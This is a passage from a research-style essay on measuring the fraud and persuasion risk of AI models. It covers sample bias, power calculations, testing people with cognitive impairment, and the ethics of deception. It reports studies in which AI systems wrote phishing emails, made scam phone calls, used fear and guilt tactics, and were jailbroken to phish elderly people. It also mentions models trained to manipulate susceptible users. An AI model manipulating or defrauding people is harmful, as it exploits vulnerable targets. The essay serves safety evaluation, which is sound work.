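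AI could also make scammers more selective. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes how attackers used to choose between mass emails, which are cheap but ineffective, and personalised ones, which work well but take a lot of time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), an experiment with 101 participants, AI did the personalising on its own. Its emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for a control group. Its profiles of targets were accurate in 88% of cases. Schneier and Raghavan point out that companies already sell detailed personal data that scammers could feed into such a tool. A scammer with good profiles may approach a less typical group than before, even if each conversation is nearly free.

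The evidence that scammers behave as the model predicts is incomplete. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a critical response, objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be what beginners have the means to copy, while better scammers make more money with something else. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for the emails, but it doesn't affect the model's cost calculation.

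Better evidence on selection comes from romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone online and then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. Workers collected each target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. This is close to what Herley would predict for a scam that takes weeks of work per victim.

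In the compound division that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that a language model could take over. Everyone interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate and polish messages. But insiders said full automation was still more expensive than trafficked labour. Compounds also left the final stage, in which the victim hands over the money, to a few senior specialists. If AI makes the chatting free but those specialists remain scarce, scammers will still have to choose which targets to pass to them, and will presumably keep choosing wealthy, trusting people.

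Gressel and colleagues also ran a trial in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%. The participants came from a university community and its networks, and most had degrees, whereas a real operation would have spent that week on people it had already screened. Both partners might persuade more people in a real scam, and nobody knows whether the AI's lead would grow or shrink.

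### Ranking two models

Developers who only want to know which of two models is more persuasive can tolerate a much worse sample. Suppose a new model has 1.5 times the effect of the old one in every group. Then it has 1.5 times the effect in any mixture of the groups, and a panel of students would give the same ratio as a perfect sample of the public. Any mixture would still rank the two models correctly if the new one were more persuasive in every group, even by different margins. The contest between AI and expert persuaders came close to meeting this condition, since the AI did significantly better in nearly every subgroup.

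A correct risk ratio can still mislead about the amount of harm. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with trials of a drug for high blood pressure. The drug cut the risk of a stroke to 0.6 times its previous level in both low-risk and higher-risk patients, but it prevented only about six strokes per 1,000 people in the low-risk group, compared with 80 per 1,000 in the other. A doctor who had studied only low-risk patients would have the right ratio for everyone but would greatly underestimate how many strokes the drug could prevent in higher-risk patients.

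Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, and the same odds ratio can mean a different increase in percentage points depending on the baseline rate. Their odds ratio of 1.52 for staking a bonus amounts to ten percentage points, because about half of the card readers staked it anyway. If an AI scammer raised the odds of compliance by the same factor, general adults in the invented example would go from 2% to 3%, and impaired adults from 12% to about 17%. The error formula at the start works for differences in percentage points but not for odds ratios, because the odds ratio for a whole population is generally not the average of the ratios in its groups.

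Sample bias can reverse the ranking of two models when one works better on people in the sample and the other works better on people outside it. In the next invented example, model A argues well, while model B is good at making lonely or confused people trust it. The groups have the same sizes and losses per victim as before.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, general adults | 2.5% | 2.0% |
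| Compliance, older adults | 3% | 4% |
| Compliance, impaired adults | 8% | 25% |
| Compliance, whole population | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Expected loss per person approached | $42 | $93 |

A panel of general adults would rank A as the more dangerous model, although B would cause more than twice the losses. A model like B is conceivable, since Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models that manipulated only the simulated users who responded to it. But the panel would be much less likely to reverse the order of two models that both persuade by supplying arguments.

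Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, provide some direct evidence that rankings are stable across groups of raters. They had 3,234 people from Prolific compare excerpts from political debates, and used their judgments to rank 22 debaters, nine AI systems and 13 computer science students. Rankings from raters of each age group, gender and political leaning closely matched the overall ranking. The match was weaker for older raters, though this could be because there were fewer of them.

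Raters ranked all nine AI systems above all the students. When software judged the same debates by formal rules of argument, the AI systems ranked much lower and the students were competitive. The choice of measure changed the ranking far more than the choice of raters did. But the raters all had some higher education and were judging other people's debates, so we can't tell from this study whether the ranking would hold among impaired people who were themselves the targets.

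Chance is often a bigger threat to a ranking of models than a biased sample is. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people persuaded ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across five models, but no two models differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Rare outcomes require even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of telling a compliance rate of 2.5% from one of 2.0%, researchers would need about 14,000 people per model. A developer with a few hundred participants should worry about the size of the sample before its composition.

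### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, make this point about trials of small loans, asking how well results from six countries can predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their model has nine terms for differences between countries, such as interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promote the loans. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of these terms remain unknown. Recruiting more borrowers in the same countries would make each country's result more precise but wouldn't add any comparisons. Similarly, adding 10,000 panel members to a study provides no information about people who never join panels.

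Boyarsky and colleagues respond by reporting a range instead of one figure. They set limits on how much each difference between countries could matter, then calculate the lowest and highest effects that fit both the data and the limits. They recommend adding the limits one at a time so readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range.

A developer could do something similar for people missing from its sample. Suppose it had measured general and older adults correctly in the first example but had no data on impaired adults. It might assume that they comply at least as often as older adults (3%) and at most ten times as often (30%). The population's compliance rate would then be between 2.15% and 2.96%, and the expected loss between about $25 and $106 per person.

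Whether the missing data matter depends on the developer's limit. If the limit were a compliance rate of 4%, the model would pass under any of these assumptions, and testing impaired people would not change the decision. If the limit were an expected loss of $50, the model could be above or below it, and no number of extra panel members would show which.

Safety margins, such as Google's alert threshold, help only if they are larger than the error in the estimate. Suppose a company set its critical level at a loss of $40 per person approached and its alert threshold at $20. Testing on a panel of general adults would give an estimated loss of $10 and trigger no alert, even though the true loss of $51.70 was already above the critical level.

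## Which sampling designs would correct the distortion?

A safety margin is a poor substitute for a better sample when nobody knows how large the error is. Researchers can adjust the sample they have or recruit different people. Adjusting is cheap but works only for groups already in the data. Recruiting costs more, mainly because the people who matter most for fraud losses are rare.

### How many people would it take?

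Suppose a human caller gets 5% of people with cognitive impairment to comply, and researchers want to know whether an AI caller gets 10%. They assign people at random to two arms, one for each caller. By convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *a* and *b* are the two compliance rates, each arm needs about this many people:

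*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% requires 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 impaired people per arm. If impaired people make up 3% of the public and nobody screens for them, researchers would need to recruit about 29,000 people to fill two arms. With only 100 impaired people per arm, they could reliably detect an increase from 5% only if the rate rose to about 17% or more.

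Testing whether AI affects one group more than another takes a much larger sample than measuring its overall effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. The overall effect is the difference between two averages. The difference between two groups' effects involves four averages, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is twice as large. Estimating it as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people.

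| Question | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Does AI raise compliance from 5% to 10% in one group? | about 860 |
| The same question, if only 3% of recruits belong to the group | about 29,000 |
| Is the AI effect five points larger in one group than in another? | about 3,500 |
| Is it 2.5 points larger? | about 14,000 |

The last two rows assume that outcomes vary about as much in both groups and that half of the participants are impaired. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives a similar example in which an effect is 70% smaller in a second group. A study that needed 100 people to find the original effect then needs 800 to confirm the difference. The multiple depends on whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses, and on how large it is in each group. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 such patterns.

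Small studies often miss such differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. If a study has 80% power to detect an overall effect, it has only 10% power to detect a difference between groups that is half as large as that effect. The estimates that reach significance will, on average, be more than three times too large. This is reason for caution about the finding that older Polish voters were harder to persuade, and about the link between cognition and persuasion in Kobe. Tamura and colleagues calculated that their 130 participants gave them enough power to detect only an odds ratio of about 3.5 or more, equivalent to a rise from 50% to at least 78%.

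### Reweighting an online panel

The easiest correction is to reweight the sample to match official statistics. This may be enough for a trial of political persuasion, since reweighting barely changed the main results of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample, and it is unreliable when the sample includes only a few of the group's members. In the invented scam from the previous section, impaired adults are 3% of the population, comply 12% of the time and lose $10,000 each. Suppose a developer tests it on 10,000 panel members, of whom ten are impaired instead of the expected 300. Reweighting would count each of the ten 30 times. There is a 28% chance that none of them would comply, and the developer would then estimate the expected loss at about $16 per person, when the true figure is $51.70. Each one who did comply would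 add $30 to the estimate, so the result would depend largely on what one or two people did.

Weighting also can't correct false answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in samples more representative assume accurate responses. If a 30-year-old has claimed to be 80 to get into a study, giving older respondents more weight increases the error.

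### Probability panels

Probability panels recruit people by inviting residents of randomly chosen addresses to join. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three such panels, one of them Pew's own, with three opt-in samples. Each had about 5,000 American adults, and Pew weighted all six the same way. On 28 questions about subjects such as health and work, all with reliable government figures for comparison, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6.

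Much of the error in the opt-in samples seems to have come from people who answer yes regardless of the question. About 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such people would look like victims in a test of compliance with a scammer.

Random selection can also make participants resemble the target population, on average, even in ways that nobody measured, which reweighting can't do. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) describes experiments that draw their participants at random from that population before assigning them to arms. A truly random sample of adults would include the right share of people with failing judgement, whether or not anyone tested for it.

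Real panels fall short of this because people can decline. The company knows how likely it is to pick an address, but not how likely the person living there is to join. All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, so their members are probably more civic-minded than average. Someone with dementia who can't deal with a letter from a survey company is also unlikely to join.

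Pew's figures also show how accurately the panels measure facts about people, not treatment effects. Coppock and colleagues found that treatment effects often match across samples that differ in many ways. Switching to a probability panel may therefore do much more to improve an estimate of how many people comply than an estimate of how much the AI increases compliance. The switch would help a developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it probably wouldn't change the ranking of two models.

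Pew Research Center notes that recruiting enough members of a small group can be particularly costly for panels that recruit from randomly selected addresses.

### Oversampling by cognition instead of age

In the invented example, a proportional sample of 3,000 adults would include about 90 impaired people. Researchers who oversample might recruit 1,500 impaired people, then weight them down to 3% when calculating results for the whole population.

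The right amount of oversampling depends on what the developer wants to know. A standard rule in survey statistics allots places to each group in proportion to its population share multiplied by how much the outcome varies within it. To estimate the compliance rate in the example, only about 7% of the sample should be impaired. To estimate the expected loss, about half should be, because a few large losses among impaired people make up most of the total. With 3,000 participants, the second allocation would cut the margin of error on the expected loss from about $21 to $7. A proportional sample would need nearly 26,000 people to be as precise. (These figures treat the loss per victim as known.)

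Oversampling everyone over 65 would be simpler, but at the rates from Northern Ireland only 22% of them have an impairment, so it would mostly add people without one. Age is more useful for deciding whom to screen. To find 1,500 people with an impairment, researchers would have to test about 6,800 people over 65, compared with 50,000 adults of all ages in the invented example.

A short test will misclassify some people, however. If it catches 80% of impaired people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, only about 53% of the older people it flags will be impaired. The flagged group's results will therefore understate the difference between impaired and healthy people.

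Longer tests are more accurate but cost more. Tamura and colleagues paid each older participant 10,000 yen for two days that included a full intelligence test, yet none had a reported history of dementia. Careful testing doesn't bring in impaired participants unless researchers deliberately recruit them. For a larger project, a detailed cognitive assessment within the Health and Retirement Study, the US National Institutes of Health paid about $2.6 million in 2015, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

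### Adding a test to an ageing study

Long-running studies of ageing already include cognitive testing, so Yu and colleagues, for example, could run the Chicago experiment without adding any cognitive tests. If an ageing study continues long enough, researchers can also check whether people who complied later developed dementia.

Cohorts are small, though, and they shrink as people die or withdraw. In Chicago, 1,292 people had completed the assessment of decision-making, but 521 had died by October 2021 and another 100 had withdrawn or declined further contact. The researchers wrote to 644 of the remaining 671. Of the 82 with dementia, 19 spoke to the caller. At that rate, researchers would have to combine many cohorts, because they would need to contact about 3,700 people with dementia to get the 860 conversations needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

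Most of the Chicago participants lived in retirement communities, subsidised housing or retirement homes, so their results need adjusting before they can be applied to older Americans in general. Researchers also can't use the same cohort to test every new model, because after two or three fake scams its members would start to suspect every call, and some might leave a study that depends on keeping them.

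The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) has a nationally drawn sample and carries short extra modules. HRS's *Experimental Modules* lists some on housing conditions and on the help people need but don't get. A few questions about scams would fit this format better than a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot. The study may be more useful for its data on how cognition varies across the older population, which researchers could use to weight results from other studies.

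### Recruiting known fraud victims

People who have lost money to a scammer are obvious candidates for the sample, since they complied when the stakes were real. But a list of complainants leaves out the roughly 95% of victims who never report, so the customer records from the FTC's cases against companies would be a better source.

Even a complete list of victims might not reliably predict who will comply next, since past victims in the Chicago experiment were no more likely to comply than others. Victims of fake job offers may also have little in common with victims of fake technical support.

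Researchers could learn more by comparing victims with people who received the same offer and refused it. If the victims were lonelier or had weaker memories, an evaluation should recruit more people with those traits. Victims can also say how much they lost and what they had left.

### Linking a small sample to a large panel

A developer that can't test impaired people on every model could test them once and then rely on an online panel. This works only if both samples do some of the same tasks.

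Suppose the panel and the high-risk sample both receive the same call from a fake bank. On the panel, 2% of people comply with a human caller and 3% with an AI caller. In the high-risk sample, the rates are 8% and 12%, so the AI caller's effect is four times as large, at four percentage points instead of one. If the next model adds 1.5 points on the panel, the developer would predict an increase of six points in the high-risk group without testing it again.

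The "small" sample can't be very small, since detecting a rise from 8% to 12% takes about 880 people per arm. The prediction also assumes that the ratio of four holds for the new model. It would fail for a model that was especially good at winning the trust of confused people, which is the kind of model a developer most needs to catch. As a precaution, the developer can give both samples several tasks, predict the high-risk group's result on one task from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual result. If the prediction is badly wrong, the developer shouldn't use the link.

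### Carrying results from one population to another

The linked design is a simple case of what statisticians call transporting a result. Researchers usually estimate the effect for each type of person in the experiment, use a survey to find how common each type is in the target population, and average the effects using those shares as weights. This is the sum of *p* × *t* from the previous section. They can also weight the participants directly. Entropy balancing, for example, finds weights that make the sample's averages match the population's while keeping the weights as even as possible.

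All these methods assume that people with the same measured characteristics respond alike, whether or not they took part. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) warns that the answer will probably be biased if the data omit a characteristic that changes the effect. For example, a researcher who records age, sex and education but not memory could match the sample perfectly to the older population on all three and still misjudge how susceptible that population is to fraud.

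The methods also need every type of person to have some chance of entering the experiment. *Generalizing Randomized Trial Findings to a Target Population* (2020) adds that everyone needs some chance of entering the population survey too. If the survey leaves out care homes, it can't show how many people in them have dementia. Government surveys are rarely simple random samples, though researchers often treat them that way, so researchers should use the weights that come with the survey.

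*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses the earlier question of whether the available data are sufficient. Researchers state where they think the two populations differ, and the algorithm determines whether they can calculate the effect in the target population and which measurements they would need. The starting assumptions are a matter of judgement. If researchers wrongly assume that crowdworkers and pensioners differ only in age, the algorithm will produce a formula that gives the wrong effect.

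*Designing Transportable Experiments* (2020) notes that most of this work adjusts the results of experiments that have already finished. Planning the sample in advance is safer. If an AI evaluation used the same cognitive test as a large survey of older people, researchers would know how common each range of scores is in the population and could recruit participants in every range.

### Estimating the effect on the worst-affected group

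When researchers don't know which group to worry about, they can choose a minimum group size, such as 3% of the sample, and estimate the average effect in the worst-affected group at least that large. Jeong and Namkoong (2020) propose this method in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*. They use part of the data to predict the effect on each person from their characteristics. They then rank the people in the rest of the data by predicted effect, average the effects for the top 3% with a correction for prediction errors, and repeat the process with the parts swapped.

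Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to compliance among general adults, one point among older adults and six points among impaired adults, with the groups in the same proportions as before. The average effect is about 0.7 points overall, two points in the worst-affected 15% and six points in the worst-affected 3%.

The method can find groups that nobody would have thought to check, because it considers combinations of characteristics. In one of Jeong and Namkoong's examples, the estimated effect of public health insurance on doctor visits among Hispanic US citizens reversed depending on whether they had a professional degree. Separate breakdowns by ethnicity and by education could hide this.

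However, the method can't measure effects on people missing from the sample. In the invented example, a panel with no impaired members would give a worst-case effect of one point instead of six. Jeong and Namkoong say that a study must include varied groups for the method to offer a meaningful guarantee, and they recommend looking at smaller shares when the sample is unrepresentative. But studying smaller shares requires larger samples. In a trial with 10,000 people, the worst-affected 3% is 300 people, or about 150 per arm, far fewer than the 430 per arm needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

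### What the test should ask people to do

Even a well-chosen sample is of little use if the task is unrealistic. According to the FTC, scams that began on social media cost every age group under 80 more in 2025 than scams that began any other way, but people aged 80 and over lost more to scams that began with a phone call. A typed conversation is therefore a reasonable test for most adults but a poor one for the oldest. The channel also limits who can take part, since only 223 of the 644 older people in Chicago had a valid email address on file.

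Telephone tests can be cheap. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people from Prolific played the secretary of an invented company and took three calls from an AI voice system, which tried to get confidential details in one of them. They earned £12 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes, or roughly £3 each. Overall, 52% gave the details away, including 46 of the 60 whose only instructions were to play the part professionally.

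Of the 1,099 people who started the study, most left without finishing. The participants' average age was 37, and the oldest was 68. They had nothing of their own to lose. The study also had no human caller for comparison, so we can't tell how much AI added.

The choice of outcome matters as well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, then eight persuasion strategies, by their effects on attitudes and on petition signing. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). With so few points to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But supplying information about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for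 changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who did. The group that looks most susceptible may therefore depend on whether researchers measure opinions or actions. An evaluation of fraud should measure whether people disclose information or pay. For instance, researchers can give each participant a private code and a small balance, then record whether they reveal the code or transfer the money.

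Many expensive scams also take weeks. Gressel and colleagues tried a seven-day version, but ten of their 32 participants withdrew. The 46% and 18% who installed an app were ten and four people. The AI and the human also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap.

A month-long trial is feasible too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with daily reminders. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The study measured whether people would choose an AI or a human in various situations, but a similar trial could end with a request for money.

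The request should come soon after the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect any effect of their fundraising chatbot when they offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

### A proposed test for a new model

The design proposed below is meant to measure how much a new model adds to the harm from scams, and for whom.

| Participants | Source | Number | Task |
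|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 without impairment | Probability panel | 1,800 | One conversation with an AI or a human |
| Adults over 65 without impairment | Probability panel | 1,800 | The same |
| Adults of any age with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia | Ageing studies and memory clinics | 1,800 | The same |
| Volunteers from all three groups | As above | 1,300 | Two weeks of daily contact with an AI or a human |
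| Online panel members | Commercial panel | 12,000 | The same scam by text, with the new model, the previous model or a human |

In the first three groups, half of the participants would deal with the new model and half with a human who had the same goal and background information. At least 30 people should share the human role so that the result doesn't depend on one gifted persuader. Half of the conversations would be by phone and half by text. That makes 450 people for each combination of group, channel and persuader (AI or human), enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. With the channels combined, 900 people in each group would deal with the model and 900 with a human, enough to test whether the AI effect differs between two groups by five points.

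These numbers count people who have a conversation. For phone calls, the software should assign each person to the AI or the human only after they answer, since otherwise the two arms might reach different people. The researchers should also record how many calls it took to reach each person. In Chicago, the first round of calls reached 125 people and the second reached 61 more.

The main trial would miss small effects where compliance is rare. If 2% of general adults comply with a human, a trial with 900 people per arm could detect only a rise to about 4.3% or more. The online panel, with 4,000 people per arm, could detect a rise from 2% to 3%. If a third of the volunteers for daily contact dropped out, about 430 would remain in each arm, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% overall but not to compare the three groups.

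Everyone in the first three groups would take the same cognitive test on an earlier day. They would also answer questions about loneliness, recent bereavement, debt, AI use and how much money they could move within a week. The main outcome would be whether a person revealed the private code or transferred the study balance. Participants' opinions of the caller would be a secondary outcome.

At the Northern Irish rates, finding 1,800 impaired people from scratch would require testing about 8,200 people over 65, so several developers would probably have to share the cost. New models also appear too often to repeat the full trial for each one. A developer could run the online panel for every release and repeat the full trial once a year, or sooner if the panel effect rose by half or the shared tasks stopped predicting the high-risk results.

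The developer should publish the analysis plan and the risk limit before collecting any data, and then follow these rules:

1. Report compliance for each group, channel and caller in percentages, with margins of error and not only as odds ratios.
2. Give compliance both as a share of the people contacted and as a share of those who had a conversation.
3. State how many people in each group failed a check, declined or dropped out, and from which arm.
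4. Weight the results to the target population, and report the expected loss as well as the compliance rate.
5. Label any estimate for the worst-affected 3% as exploratory.
6. Compare the risk limit with the upper end of the margin of error, not with the central estimate.
7. For people the trial could not include, such as those with severe dementia, publish the lowest and highest plausible results, and use the highest when deciding whether to release the model.

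## Can people with impaired judgement be tested, or must something stand in for them?

The trial proposed in the previous section needs 1,800 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and a caller who tries to trick them. An ethics board might well refuse to approve it, because people who can't see through a scam may also be unable to weigh up a consent form. But if they are left out, a developer could take the absence of bad results for them as a sign that they are safe. *Protecting and empowering adults with capacity-affecting conditions* (Redley, Heywood and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers routinely exclude such people because they are often judged unable to consent. According to Yu and colleagues, most fraud studies based on surveys or interviews don't recruit the oldest people or those with cognitive impairment.

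At the Northern Irish rates, about 72% of impaired people over 65 have only mild cognitive impairment, and most of them can probably decide for themselves whether to join a study. Consent is harder to get from people with more advanced dementia, and for tests that work only if participants don't expect them.

### Who can agree to take part?

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. In England and Wales, researchers must assume that people have capacity unless there is proof that they don't, according to the Health Research Authority's guide *Mental Capacity Act*. A person lacks capacity if a condition affecting the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The same person might be able to consent to a short questionnaire but not to two weeks of daily conversations with a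 chatbot. An unwise decision doesn't prove a lack of capacity, so researchers can't infer that someone lacks capacity just because they fell for a scam.

Under this law, nobody can consent on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. Researchers instead ask a "consultee", usually an unpaid carer or relative, what the person would have wanted. If the consultee advises against taking part, they must leave the person out. By contrast, the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) allows a "legally authorized representative" to consent for someone else.

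The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires the research to be connected with the participant's condition, and there must be good reason to think that a study of people with capacity would not work as well. If participants can't benefit, the research must aim at knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the condition, and the risk to them must be negligible. A study of how dementia changes people's responses to AI callers could plausibly qualify, since carers could use the results. A routine test of each new model would be much harder to justify, which is another reason to test impaired people once and rely on a linked online panel for later models.

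A developer also couldn't approve such a study itself. Only certain health service, social care and defence committees can approve one, which excludes university committees. The committee that supervised the DeepMind experiments was internal to the company, although independent academics chaired it.

One safeguard bars researchers from doing anything to which a person without capacity appears to object, except to protect that person from harm or discomfort. This is especially awkward for research on scams, because a real fraudster keeps pushing when the target hesitates, while a researcher would have to stop. A lawful test could therefore measure how many people comply with a polite request, but not how many give in under pressure.

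### When may researchers deceive people?

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an ethics board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must explain the study afterwards "whenever appropriate". Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Since many older people already get scam calls, a board might accept a test call that takes nothing from them. But a test letter about a breach of pension records could worry an anxious person for weeks, even if such letters are common.

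Brief, harmless behavioural studies are exempt from most of these rules. HHS gives the example of participants dividing a small sum of money, which resembles some of the DeepMind tasks. If the study involves deception, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be misled about its nature or purpose. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find the study offensive or embarrassing, which is a hard condition to meet when it tests whether they can be fooled. The rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or support, so a company that pays for its own trial may fall outside them.

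Psychologists also have a professional standard, quoted in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*. They may deceive participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They must not deceive participants about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

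### Two studies, two kinds of consent

The Chicago experiment with the fake government agency and the Reuters phishing test both had ethics board approval, but they treated consent very differently. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the phishing test.

| | Fake government agency | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 644 members of an ageing cohort | 108 unpaid volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club |
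| What they had agreed to | Yearly clinical evaluations and data sharing | A "behavioral study on emails" |
| Consent to the experiment itself | Not sought, because of the deception | Given in advance |
| Debriefing | Unfinished when the paper appeared | A web page immediately after a click |

Yu and colleagues didn't ask for further consent, so wary people couldn't opt out of the experiment and nobody knew to expect it. This is a large part of what makes the results valuable, but it also left participants deceived until they were debriefed. The researchers had planned a discussion with them and a talk about fraud, but the pandemic disrupted these plans, and the debriefing was still in progress when the paper came out in September 2023, 21 months after the experiment ended. Given the participants' ages, some had probably died without learning that the agency was invented. The pandemic was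 well into its second year when the calls began, so the researchers could have prepared to debrief people by phone or post. The paper doesn't describe any separate procedure for the 82 participants with dementia.

The Reuters volunteers agreed to receive emails for a study, and those who clicked found out at once what had happened. The published accounts describe no debriefing for those who didn't click. Heiding and Lermen think that knowing about the study and getting several emails within a few days may have made people more cautious than usual, in which case the result understates the danger.

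Some evidence suggests that a warning makes a difference. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people sorted 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of the people that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling real emails from fake ones, not just more suspicious of everything.

The Reuters volunteers had a vaguer warning, and agreeing to a study on emails could also have made them less careful, since they may have clicked a link because they thought it was part of the study. The computer club members probably knew more about email than most people their age, which would lower the click rate. We can't tell which of these effects was largest, so the Reuters result could be too high or too low.

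### How to make a test safer

Researchers running an ageing study could combine the advantages of both approaches by asking participants, while they have the capacity to consent, whether they would accept being misled at some unannounced time in the next two years. Most would probably have stopped watching for the test by the time it came. Since the study already measures everyone's cognition, the researchers could also compare the cognition of those who agreed and those who refused.

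In England and Wales, this agreement would no longer count as consent if a member later lost capacity. The HRA explains that researchers should still consider it as a statement of the person's wishes, but they would need approval under the Act and a consultee's advice. The consultee may also be the person who usually answers the phone or warns the participant about strange callers, so consulting them months in advance without giving the date of the call would help.

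The request itself should be harmless. The private code suggested in the previous section, unlike the digits of a Social Security number, would be worthless to a thief. The story could be about a delivery or an appointment instead of a threat to someone's pension. This would worry participants less, but the test would reveal less about scams that rely on fear.

Each call needs a stopping rule, such as ending at the first sign of distress, and so does the study as a whole. Under guidance from the College of Radiographers (2007), researchers must stop if the study no longer meets the legal conditions, for instance because the risk turns out to be more than negligible. If the caller is an AI, a member of staff should listen and be able to end the call, because the model may produce statements that nobody approved.

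Researchers should explain the deception before the call ends, including to people who refused the request. Someone with a poor memory may forget the explanation but still feel that something is wrong with their account. A letter and a second call the next day would help, and so would telling a relative, if the participant has agreed.

Some tests don't require deceiving participants. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), older adults learned about fraud by taking part in scams simulated by a language model. They became better at spotting the signs of fraud than a control group. Researchers could use the same format to compare an AI scammer with a human one, although the study warns that unexpected replies from a model could harm older participants. The main drawback is that participants who know the scam is simulated are already on guard. In the phishing study by Pehlivanoglu and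 colleagues, laboratory results were only weakly related to behaviour at home.

### Can a language model play the victim?

Developers can avoid the ethical problem by having a language model play the person being persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their experiments with real people, and counted the manipulative tactics in both sets of conversations about policy.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated participants | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real participants |
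|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Persuade, without being told to manipulate | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the participant decide | 1.9% | Not tested |

The simulations ranked the two sets of instructions in the same order as the tests with real people, and the same three tactics were the most common: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging an out-group. But the rates of manipulation were more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They were also free to make the chatbot more adversarial when no real person would read its messages, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations. Simulations like these could help a developer compare versions of a model, but not estimate how often it manipulates real people.

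These figures concern propensity. Efficacy is harder to simulate, because the instructions may already determine the result. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated participants high or low expertise and high or low resistance, and told those low in both that they usually accept the assistant's advice. If such a participant changes its position, it may just be following instructions. A developer who told a model to act like a confused and trusting 85-year-old would have the same problem, because the developer would be assuming the susceptibility it wanted to measure.

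A description of age or illness that doesn't mention gullibility would avoid this circularity, but only if the model could predict how such people behave. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the accuracy of simulations varies between tasks and populations. Adding personal characteristics improves accuracy modestly on average. It helps most when those characteristics explain differences in how real people respond, which researchers rarely check beforehand. The wording of the description can also change the results.

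Other recent studies examine whether simulated people seem realistic or consistent. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three experts rated excerpts from interviews, half with real people and half with simulated ones. The simulated people scored 3.51 for realism and the real ones 3.34, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Elder-Sim* (2026) produced simulated older people whose personalities stayed stable when the researchers repeated scenarios, but left comparison with real encounters over time to future research. A simulated person could pass both tests and still give money to a scammer far more or less often than a real one.

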